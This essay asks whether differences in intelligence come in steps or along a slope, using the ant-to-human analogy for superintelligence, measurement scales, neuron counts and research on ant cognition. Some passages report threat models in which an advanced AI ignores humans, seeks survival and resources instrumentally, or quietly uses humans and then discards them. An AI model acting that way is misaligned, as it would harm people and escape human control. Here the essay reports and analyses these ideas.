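# Are differences in intelligence steps or a slope? The ant-to-human comparison and what it shows about advanced AI

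## What the ant comparison claims, and what a "step" in intelligence can mean

Writers who warn about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have used the ant comparison for at least a decade. In its usual form, the comparison is that a superintelligent AI would be to humans as humans are to ants. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built one. The analogy gives people some sense of how large the gap might be.

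The ant comparison also assumes that minds in general can differ by steps. An ant and a person seem to be on separate steps rather than at two points on one slope, and anyone who accepts the comparison has half accepted that there may be another step above ours. Long before computers existed, biologists and philosophers were arguing about whether minds differ by steps or only by degree.

### The comparison in use

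A well-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from Reddit users in October 2015. On 8 October, the news agency UPI (2015) reported his reply to a teacher who asked what to tell her students about AI. Hawking wrote that the risk lies in competence, not malice. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He used the passage again in his last writings, which are excerpted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

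In Hawking's anthill remark, the ants lose because they are in the way of somebody else's goal, and he doesn't estimate how much cleverer than us the machine would be. The MIT professor Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, and in a different one Hawking says that an AI able to improve itself without human help might come to exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

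In his version of the comparison, published on his blog Wait But Why in January 2015, Tim Urban drew the range of biological cognitive capacity as a staircase and asked readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans. He wrote that its advantage over us would be as vast as ours over chimpanzees. A machine near the top of the staircase, he wrote, would be to us "as we are to ants", and could spend years trying and failing to teach us the simplest part of what it knew. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser said Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in almost a decade. He also gave a long list of corrections, on topics ranging from the number of neurons in a brain to the reading of expert surveys, but none of them concerns the staircase.

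More recent versions of the comparison vary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use a boot instead of a dam. elDiarioAR's *Nate Soares* quotes them as saying that a boot does not hate an ant, but does not take it into account either. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, grants that within 200 years we "might seem like ants" to superintelligent machines, but argues that the machines would have good reason to keep us. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses chickens instead of ants, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Others use no animal. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. That is a claim about amount, so it only makes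 sense if there is some scale on which intelligence can be a thousand times greater.

### Four claims in one image

The comparison combines four claims: the gap between the AI and humans would be very large, humans could not understand the AI, the AI would be indifferent to humans, and humans would have nothing to bargain with. All four are true of ants in relation to us, which is probably why the comparison seems like a single claim. But each can be true without the other three.

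A large gap by itself would look like the mind Urban describes, which thinks like a human but a million times faster, so that it gets through a decade of human thinking in about five minutes. That speed is an enormous advantage, but a person could still follow every thought the mind has, given the decade. The mind might be fond of people, and it might also need them, since, as Muehlhauser points out, learning sometimes means waiting for a slow process in the world to finish, and even a one-second experiment is slow for a mind that fast.

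Failing to understand another creature is weak evidence that it is superior. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy remarks in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that humans cannot learn animal "languages" any more than animals can learn chess. People who cannot understand a dolphin's whistles do not conclude that it is far superior to them or has no interest in them, and they can still bargain with it by offering fish.

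People can be indifferent to others who are just as intelligent. Governments that build reservoirs have flooded human villages as well as anthills, and the engineers were no cleverer than the villagers, who understood the plans and could hire lawyers. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee indifference. Hawking told another questioner, in the exchange that Tegmark reprinted, that an AI designed by people can in principle have any goals. He added that a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and resources as a means to its other goals, but that is a separate argument and does not depend on ants. A gap in intelligence makes indifference dangerous. Soares says in Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026) that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that a much more capable one would only have to compete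 with us for the same resources to be dangerous.

A penniless patient has nothing to bargain with, even if his doctor is kind, equal to him in intelligence and someone he understands. Stock describes roughly the opposite situation, in which machines far outclass us in intelligence but we are still useful to them because we build the power stations, make the chips and dig up the rare earths. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the humans in his scenario do not know that they are serving anybody and so never get to bargain. He also sketches how the arrangement could end. After a century of building robots that can do everything humans do, the humans have become dispensable because the machines can do the work themselves, though the gap in intelligence need not have changed.

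The four claims support one another to some extent. A very large gap makes it more likely that we would fail to understand the AI, and a creature that cannot talk to you will find it hard to bargain with you. But the evidence for each claim is different, and only the claim about understanding needs steps, at least in Urban's strong form, where no amount of patient teaching would help. A gap on a slope can be any size, and indifference and a weak bargaining position depend on what the AI wants and what it can get without us.

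### Degree and kind

Two minds differ in degree when they have the same abilities and one has more of them. They differ in kind when one can do something that the other cannot do at all, however much time or training it gets. Without that last condition, every slow learner would count as a different kind of mind. Urban makes the empirical claim that chimpanzees differ from humans in kind. He argues that human brains contain modules for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning that chimpanzee brains lack, so a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still not assemble a complicated model with a set of tools, even in ten years.

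Computer science has a standard, undisputed example of such a difference. Suppose a machine has to read a row of opening and closing brackets, one at a time, and report whether they balance, but has a fixed number of internal states, say ten, and no other memory. If it is given eleven rows, containing from one to eleven opening brackets, at least two of them must leave it in the same state, perhaps the row of four and the row of seven. If four closing brackets are then added to each of those two rows, the machine will give the same answer for both, although the first balances and the second does not. A machine with a hundred states, or a billion, can handle longer rows but eventually fails in the same way. A machine with expandable memory has no such limit, because it can add one to a tally at each opening bracket, subtract one at each closing bracket, and check that the tally never drops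 below zero and ends at zero.

So the fixed machines differ from one another in degree, and all of them differ in kind from the machine with expandable memory. This distinction is harder to apply to animals, because no physical thing has unlimited memory. If no row is ever more than twenty brackets deep, a fixed machine with enough states makes no mistakes, and an observer who saw only the results could not tell which kind of machine produced them. A difference in kind is a difference in how something works, and tests of its behavior may not reveal it.

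### Three places where a step can occur

A step function is a curve that stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again. Urban's staircase, read literally, is a step function. A threshold effect is a large change in results caused by a small change in a quantity that grows smoothly. People easily confuse the two because a graph of the results may look the same in both cases.

A step in intelligence can be a jump in architecture, performance or effects, and a kettle on a stove illustrates all three. The water warms smoothly, but near 100 degrees Celsius it starts to turn to steam, and molecules that had clung together as a liquid fly about separately. This change in organisation corresponds to a step in architecture, such as a new kind of memory or a new route for information between parts of the brain. The kettle also begins to whistle after several minutes of silence, which corresponds to a step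 in performance, a sudden rise in success on some task. If the steam drives an engine, a few degrees determine whether a mill runs. That corresponds to a step in effects, a sudden rise in what a mind or a species can do to the world.

A step in effects can occur without a step in architecture. Bathwater stays liquid as it warms from 35 to 50°C, but somewhere in that range it becomes too hot to sit in. Cooking pots produced steam for thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine to drive a mill, and steam's effects on the world then jumped although the steam itself was the same. Someone who cites cities and spacecraft as proof that the human brain works on a new principle is inferring a step in architecture from a step in effects, and that inference needs other evidence.

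Urban's post uses all three senses. The modules concern architecture, the model kit concerns performance, and the example of a chimpanzee who can see a skyscraper but never grasp that humans built it relies largely on effects. He also writes that evolution improved the brain "slowly and gradually", with intelligence rising until it trips a wire and sets off an explosion. This describes a slope with a threshold rather than a staircase. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the smallest rise in intelligence turns some problems from "impossible" to "obvious". That would be true even if a mind improved perfectly smoothly, without becoming a new sort of mind, and met problems of fixed difficulty.

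The staircase picture also implies that those on a higher step can do everything that those below can do. Yampolskiy denies this for humans and other animals. He says each species is general over its own set of tasks, and these sets overlap without one containing the rest. He still sees differences in kind rather than a slope, since he thinks a truly general AI will do things no human can, just as humans do things no animal can.

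### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual definitions of superintelligence describe how well a machine performs and do not mention different kinds of intelligence. In the 1960s, the mathematician I.J. Good wrote of a machine that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. A current petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes both. A system could meet either description by doing the same things as humans much better or faster, even if it did nothing that is beyond every human.

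The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's post on the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at jobs that divide into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The post compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a quality superintelligence must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

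Only quality superintelligence involves a difference in kind. The other two forms involve differences of degree, even when those differences are extreme. According to the chapter, for example, the components of digital hardware are ten million times faster than neurons. Urban recognized that his ant comparison depends on quality superintelligence, and he called speed secondary.

Even here, the wording is looser than the definition of a difference in kind. Humans "in practice" cannot do a task that would take a person ten thousand years, but the obstacle is time, and a faster human-like mind could overcome it. Bostrom also distinguishes what each of the three forms can do directly from what it can do indirectly. He holds that their indirect reach is the same, since any of them could eventually build the others. Yampolskiy goes further and merges the forms, arguing that a truly general AI could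 do whatever any of them does. But he has defined such an AI as one that can learn anything learnable, so the merger follows from his definition and is not evidence that anyone can build one.

### Darwin's claim

The modern dispute over degree and kind goes back to Charles Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagines an ape judging its own abilities dispassionately. The ape would admit that it could plot to plunder a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but could not conceive of making the stone into a tool, much less do mathematics or metaphysics. Darwin's ape closely resembles Urban's chimpanzee in front of the skyscraper, but Darwin draws the opposite conclusion, that the difference in mind, great as it is, is "certainly one of degree and not of kind".

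Darwin's reason is that other animals also have memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason, often in an incipient state and sometimes in a well-developed one. He answers the objection that only humans have abstraction and self-consciousness by saying that these may be incidental results of other faculties that have advanced very far, mainly through long use of a highly developed language. In the terms above, Darwin accepts a wide gap in performance but denies a step in architecture. His reply depends heavily on language, and it leaves open whether language is itself an extension of an old faculty or a new part.

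Darwin compared the ant with the scale insect, a very inert relative, to show that a difference of degree can be huge. He judged the mental gap between the two insects to be greater than the gap between a human and the highest of the other mammals. He also thought the gap between a lamprey and an ape was much wider than the one between an ape and a human. He estimated these gaps by eye, without the scale covering all these animals that he would have needed to say which gap was wider.

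## Measuring intelligence across species, and how the choice of scale makes or removes a step

Darwin judged the gaps between animals' minds without measuring them. To show that one gap is wider than another, or that a curve jumps, we need numbers, and the conclusion depends heavily on what kind of numbers we use.

### What "1,000 times smarter" would mean

In 1946 the psychologist S.S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the conclusions they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race, for example, show that the second runner finished after the winner, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. (In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.) A ratio scale has a true zero, as length and weight do, and "twice as much" is meaningful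 only on a ratio scale.

Test makers produce IQ scores by ranking people of the same age and fitting the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. IQ is therefore not a true interval scale, though it looks like one, and someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. An ant has no IQ because the ranking includes only people.

In a post on X, Alexandr Wang of Meta described superintelligence as "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* dates the post to 22 November 2026. Wang was arguing that humans could hardly control such a system, and the number is probably a figure of speech. Taken literally, it has no meaning without a specified ratio scale, and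 its meaning varies greatly with the scale chosen.

If a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as a human and the scale is speed, it gets through a year of human thinking in under nine hours. If the scale is the number of neurons, we would be roughly in the position of mice, since a human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. If the scale is the odds of winning at chess, a thousandfold advantage is a gap of 1,200 rating points, because each 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. About that gap already separates a world champion from an ordinary club player, who can still follow the champion's explanation of the game afterwards.

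Steps have the same problem. On an ordinal scale, we can stretch or shrink the gaps between ranks, so steps can become a slope without contradicting the data. A difference in kind is more robust. For example, the bracket-reading machine with a fixed number of states still fails on deeply nested rows whatever scale we use to report its score.

### Neuron counts on two rulers

Neuron counts have a true zero, so they form a ratio scale, though not necessarily of intelligence. The usual figure for an ant is 250,000 neurons, which seems too high for most species. *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge* (Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg, 2021) estimates cell numbers for 32 species of ants, bees and wasps. The researchers broke down each brain until only the cell nuclei were intact, counted the nuclei in small samples, and scaled the counts up to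 the whole brain. *Ant brains* (Godfrey and Gronenberg) gives a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells for ants, and *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) reports about 90,000 for a desert harvester ant. The method counts all brain cells, so the number of neurons should be somewhat lower.

The mouse figure of 71 million neurons comes from the same technique. The usual chimpanzee figure, 28 billion, is less certain than it looks because it is estimated from brain size and the pattern in other primates. The familiar human figure of 86 billion is also less certain than it looks. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence cannot justify it and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

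Suppose we mark these four animals' neuron counts on two metre-long rulers. The first is linear and runs from zero to the human count. The second runs from the ant's count to the human's and is logarithmic, so moving a given distance along it always multiplies the count by the same factor.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Place on the linear ruler | Place on the logarithmic ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
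| Harvester ant | 90,000 | 0.0001 cm | 0 cm |
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.08 cm | 48 cm |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 33 cm | 92 cm |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 cm | 100 cm |

On a linear scale, the ant and the mouse sit almost together at the bottom, and the gap between chimpanzee and human, 58 billion neurons, is about twice the distance from ant to chimpanzee. This puts humans alone on a high step. The step disappears on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a tenfold increase. The distance from ant to human is then about six units, and the stretch from chimpanzee to human is half a unit. Using the traditional count of 250,000 neurons for the ant would only reduce the total to five and a half units. Goriely's range matters more, since it puts the linear gap anywhere between 1.2 and 2.5 times the distance from ant to chimpanzee, but the choice of scale changes the picture more than any error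 in the counts.

A linear scale is right if every additional billion neurons brings the same benefit, and a logarithmic scale is right if every doubling does. Nobody has shown either. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander faced the same choice with a different measure in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He used the encephalization quotient, which is the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body, and gives it as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (five units against two), but the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold). Alexander wrote that he did not know which way to think about it.

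### What neuron counts and brain size predict

Counting neurons helps compare intelligence across species only if the count tracks intelligence, and the total number of neurons tracks it badly. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), by Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, reports that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. About 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that the researchers tentatively link to the elephant's special needs in sensing and movement. Counting only the cerebral cortex, where humans have around 16 billion neurons, puts humans ahead of the elephant. But researchers reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, than any other mammal examined, including humans.

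Total neuron counts also mislead when comparing small brains. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 neurons in a fruit fly, more than in the ants above. Godfrey and Gronenberg suggest that ants need fewer because workers do not fly, and flight requires a lot of fast visual processing. According to *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour*, the cells of the insect's centre for learning and memory make up about 24% of a pharaoh ant's brain and 5% of a fruit fly's. If the harvester ant had the same share as the pharaoh ant, it would have about 22,000 of these cells and would rank above the fly, which has about 10,000.

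Some abilities need very few neurons. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* describes models that can make basic judgments of number with four simulated units, or even with one, and the one-unit model does about as well as real honeybees. Honeybees seem to use a slower method than mammals, going through items one by one, while mammals take in a small group at a glance. A test that recorded only whether the bee succeeded would miss these differences in method and speed.

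Brain size predicts intelligence better within groups of related animals. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) took estimates of general cognitive ability for each kind of primate, drawn from a meta-analysis of many laboratory experiments, and tested which brain measurement best predicted them. Absolute brain size was the best predictor. Measures that correct for body size, such as the encephalization quotient, were only weakly related to the estimates, and measures of the neocortex were no better than measures of the whole brain.

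A pooled analysis carries over any differences between the original experiments. MacLean, Hare and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), avoided this by giving the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food out of an opaque tube through the end. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to resist grabbing at the visible food and go round to the end again. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times, then watched the experimenters move the food to container B before it could search.

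Absolute brain volume explained between 43% and 60% of the variation among species on the cylinder task and on a score combining the two tests. Brain volume corrected for body size explained only 3% of the variation in the combined score. But the Asian elephant had the largest brain in the study and the lowest score on A-not-B. Among primates, brain volume and dietary variety together explained 80% of the variation, and dietary variety had the larger independent effect. MacLean and colleagues also reconstructed the probable scores of extinct ancestors and found gradual improvement in the lineage leading to apes. This is weak evidence for a slope, because such reconstructions estimate ancestors' scores from those of their living relatives and tend to smooth over any jump.

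A later reanalysis of the same data found something more like a step. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) compares the A-not-B scores with chance, which is one in three if an animal picks among three cups at random. Only monkeys and apes scored above chance. But the comparison included just three species of birds and one rodent, so their failure to beat chance is weak evidence about either group. The step also disappears on the other task. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three birds, which have far smaller brains, do as well on it as great apes.

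The tests may not even measure self-control. *The comparative science of “self-control”* praises the size of the dataset but denies that it gives any insight into how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means passing up a small reward now for a larger one later, while the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a useless movement. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward but do poorly on the cylinder task, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the fault lies with the parrots or the task.

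### How a test can turn equal steps into a jump

Even a good test can create a step. Designers of human tests often use an item response model, which gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts success from the gap between them:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and a controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

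Suppose four animals with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 attempt a task with a difficulty of 3.5. If a is 4, their chances of success are about 0%, 0.2%, 12% and 88%. An experimenter who ran a hundred trials with each would probably see no successes from the first two animals, about a dozen from the third and nearly ninety from the fourth. The fourth animal is exactly as far above the third in ability as the third is above the second, but the experimenter might naturally conclude from these results that the fourth has a faculty the others lack.

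If we add two easier tasks, with difficulties of 1.5 and 2.5, and average the results over all three, the four animals score about 4%, 33%, 67% and 96%. The jump becomes a slope, although the animals are the same. A single task separates only animals whose abilities are near its difficulty, so the step can appear almost anywhere, depending on how hard a task the experimenter chooses.

However, the model does not prove that the steps in ability were equal. Suppose we replace each ability and difficulty with its exponential, so that the abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, and rewrite the formula as 1 / (1 + (difficulty / ability)^a). The gaps between animals now grow as ability rises, but every prediction stays the same, so no test result could favour one version over the other. This also applies to machines, since the research group Epoch AI uses a model of this type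 for its index of AI capabilities.

A deeper limitation is that the model assumes everyone falls on one line. It never assigns anyone a probability of exactly zero of passing a task, so it treats every difference as one of degree. If there were a difference in kind, or several separate abilities, the model would fit badly because some animal would pass the hard tasks and fail an easy one.

### The objection that there is no single scale

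In 1969, William Hodos and C.B.G. Campbell argued that comparative psychologists still implicitly relied on the old "ladder of nature", which places fish below rats, rats below cats, and monkeys below humans. But cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats, and all of these animals have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor. Ranking their test scores therefore doesn't show the stages through which intelligence developed.

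Euan Macphail went further in the 1980s. He proposed that, until someone proves otherwise, we should assume that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. A fish that fails a test may not be hungry enough, may not see the apparatus properly, or may have a body unsuited to working it. He made an exception for humans, because of language. His hypothesis therefore implies a sharp step between humans and all other vertebrates, from goldfish to chimpanzees, although it is sometimes taken as an attack on ranking minds. The primate results count against the claim that non-human vertebrates are equal, since some kinds of primate do better than others across many different experiments. They don't refute it, because a defender can always suggest another difference in eyesight, motivation or familiarity with materials such as transparent plastic.

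The writer Kevin Kelly applied the objection to AI in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), which calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He argues that if it had only one, we could rank animals such as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and that no evidence supports such a ranking. He says a squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns. That may overstate a squirrel's memory, but Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and recovers many of them months later. Kelly also argues that minds face trade-offs, so no machine will do everything better than we do, just as no machine today beats an average person at every physical task. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, similarly objected to treating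 intelligence as one-dimensional.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, and they cite Davis's paper as an example of the criticism. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water". In their view, a machine could have many limitations and still do the same to us.

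They are right about the order. If one mind does better than another on nearly every test, any reasonable weighting of the tests will put it first, so ranking the two doesn't require a common unit. The nutcracker would rank above a human only if we counted almost nothing except memory for seeds. Kelly's trade-offs don't change this much, because a general mind can make up for a weakness with tools. A person with a notebook can keep track of more hiding places than any bird, and an AI can use a calculator. An AI could also be dangerous without beating us at everything, just as humans can be dangerous to squirrels without beating them at everything.

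Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between humans and chimpanzees "clear and qualitative" and point to the moon landing, which is a step in effects. But that comparison sets a whole civilisation, with its stored knowledge, against individual chimpanzees. No single person could have built the rocket, and people with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000 years without flying. So the reply shows that humans can be ranked above chimpanzees without a single scale, but it does not show that the two differ in kind.

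Katja Grace, founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, has suggested a way to look for steps without agreeing on a scale. In the comments under *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), a reader guessed that general intelligence is useless to an animal until it nearly reaches the human level. Grace replied that animals should then fall into two clusters, as they do with flight, where a creature either flies or doesn't. She wrote that animals seem instead to be spread along a range, but that she might be wrong.

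### Mouse, chimpanzee, ordinary person, Einstein

The choice of scale affects forecasts of AI. Yudkowsky argued that most people picture a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein as roughly evenly spaced in intelligence. He thought the gap between mouse and chimpanzee was actually immense, while the ordinary person and Einstein (or, in another version, the village idiot and Einstein) were very close together. Alexander writes that, on this scale, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and that of Einstein the next day.

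The usual argument for this picture is that human brains are nearly identical in design. Grace replies that the smartest humans may simply be better-built copies of that design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work that goes into a fast one, and fixing it takes an afternoon, whereas designing a rocket car from nothing took two centuries. So the similarity between the cars doesn't show that a home-made car that matches the slow ones will soon match the fast ones.

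Evolution gives some reason to expect that differences in human intelligence come partly from defects. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in intelligence even if improving on the basic design were extremely hard. Grace's argument removes one reason for thinking that AI will cross the human range fast, but it does not show that AI will cross it slowly.

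A commenter asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. She answered that it would be strange for engineers to have a good design and only broken versions of it. That answer looks weaker now than in 2015, because much of the improvement in language models since then has come from training similar designs with more data and computing power.

The record in games supported Grace's view. In the AI Impacts data that Alexander reproduces, chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Progress in Go looked faster. In 1997 the best program, given an 11-stone advantage, beat an 11-year-old, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. But Go programs had also been improving fairly gradually before AlphaGo's leap. Alexander found Yudkowsky's view intuitively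 compelling and the data against it convincing, so he looked for a way to reconcile them.

One of Alexander's suggestions is that human brains are badly suited to chess. He compares them to a child's powerful gaming computer, which her parents have locked so it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be playing in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has found a more direct method. Alexander doubts that this is a full explanation, because driving uses abilities that are built into the brain, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

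He also considers that the human range might be enormous. On an invented "Zoological IQ", a mouse could score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved at a steady rate on this scale would spend most of its time within the human range. As weak evidence, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. He says this spread is about the same as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, though by his own figures the gap is somewhat larger, because a chimpanzee's brain is 500 cubic centimetres or less. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of neurons in the cortex can also differ by 100% or more between individuals. But none of these figures comes with a measure of how intelligent the people were.

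Much of the puzzle may come from comparing two different scales. Yudkowsky compares minds by how much redesign it takes to get from one to another, and on that scale any two humans are bound to be close together. The chess data measure performance, and the human range there is wide partly because people can be nearly as bad at chess as possible. Both pictures can be correct, and we can't infer either one from the other.

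How long an AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends on the task and on how engineers approach it, and it need not be fifty years. In his November 2026 post, Wang compared a reported AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859, with a top score by OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 on a competition for strong high-school students. Common Dreams reported at the time that nobody had yet verified the proof. If it holds up, AI will have gone from the level of the best high-school students to beyond the best mathematicians, on at least one problem, in about two years.

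## What ants can do, singly and as a colony

Biologists have found that a single ant can do rather a lot, and that a colony can do some things none of its members can do alone. The ant is at the bottom of the comparison because people assume it can do almost nothing.

### What one ant does

*Cataglyphis* desert ants scavenge on the salt pans of North Africa, where there are few landmarks. They make foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, and then take a direct line home. They do this by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions walked and the distance covered in each. This total, called a home vector, gives the direction and distance of the nest, so the ant doesn't need to remember its route. If an ant has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west.

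The ants judge direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. They judge distance mainly with something like a step counter, as Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed in 2006. The researchers let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to food, then glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. On the way home, normal ants began searching for the nest after about 10 metres, ants on stilts after about 15, and ants on stumps after less than six. Once the ants had also made the outward trip on their altered legs, both groups judged the distance correctly. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes a second measure of distance, based on how the ground moves past the lower part of the eye.

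So a desert ant stores a quantity that represents a place it cannot see. The quantity is very limited, however. Ants that cross hills still get the horizontal distance right, but *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* concludes that they keep no usable record of height. If an experimenter carries an ant to one side before it sets off for home, it walks to where the nest would be if nobody had moved the ant.

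Ants learn routes by sight where there are landmarks. In 2005 Martin Kohler and Rüdiger Wehner caught Australian desert ants that had almost reached home, so their home vectors were near zero, and put them back on their usual path. The ants followed it home again, apparently by recognising what they saw. Ants also learn smells quickly. In 2022 Baptiste Piqueret and colleagues gave 36 ants sugar next to the smell of laboratory-grown human cancer cells. After three trials, the ants searched longer near that smell even without sugar.

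Many ant species mark the way to food with a scent trail that other ants follow and renew. Most of the roughly 15,000 ant species use fairly simple signals like this one, according to *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour*, but a few red wood ant species have scouts that inform a regular team. Zhanna Reznikova and Boris Ryabko let such scouts find syrup in a branching maze and meet their teams outside. They then removed the scouts and gave the teams a fresh copy of the maze with no scent trail. The teams often found the right branch, and scouts had spent longer with their teams when the route had more turns. This is probably the best evidence that any ant can describe a route, but it comes largely from one research group.

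### How a colony decides

When a colony has two food sources, most of its workers usually end up at the richer one, although no ant needs to compare the two. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* explains that each ant only has to adjust its trail-laying to the quality of the food it has found. A stronger trail attracts more ants, which then strengthen it further.

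Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues measured this feedback around 1990 by giving Argentine ants a bridge with two equal branches, A and B. If A and B also stand for the number of ants that have already crossed each branch, this formula fitted the next ant's choice well:

chance of choosing A = (20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)

The first ant is equally likely to take either branch. If 60 of the first 100 ants take branch A, the next ant has a 64% chance of taking it. That is more than A's share so far, so the lead tends to grow until nearly all the ants use one branch. Chance decides which one if the branches are equal, but if one leads to better food, its heavier trail usually gives it the early lead.

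The same feedback makes it hard for a colony to switch to a shorter route. In a related experiment, Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants only a long branch for half an hour and then added a short one. Most of the ants kept to the long branch, because it already had the stronger trail.

Rock ants (*Temnothorax*) choose a nest in a more elaborate way. They live in places such as rock crevices and hollow acorns, which often fall apart. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a colony then finds a new home. Scouts inspect possible sites, and a scout that finds a suitable one goes back and leads a single nestmate to it, a slow process called tandem running. The recruit inspects the site independently and may then start recruiting others. Scouts recruit faster to better sites, so those sites fill up faster.

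A scout that returns to the site also gauges how many nestmates are there, which takes about two minutes, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*. If the number has reached a threshold called the quorum, the scout stops leading nestmates one at a time and starts carrying them, which *Migration control* reports is three times as fast. The better site usually reaches its quorum first, and the rest of the colony soon moves in.

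An ant may only need to accept or reject a site, without judging more precisely how good it is. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* shows with a model that the colony can choose well if each ant accepts any site above its own fixed standard and otherwise keeps looking. Suppose the ants' standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Then 80% of the ants that visit a site of quality 8 will accept it, compared with 50% for a site of quality 5, so the better site gains recruiters faster even if no ant has seen both.

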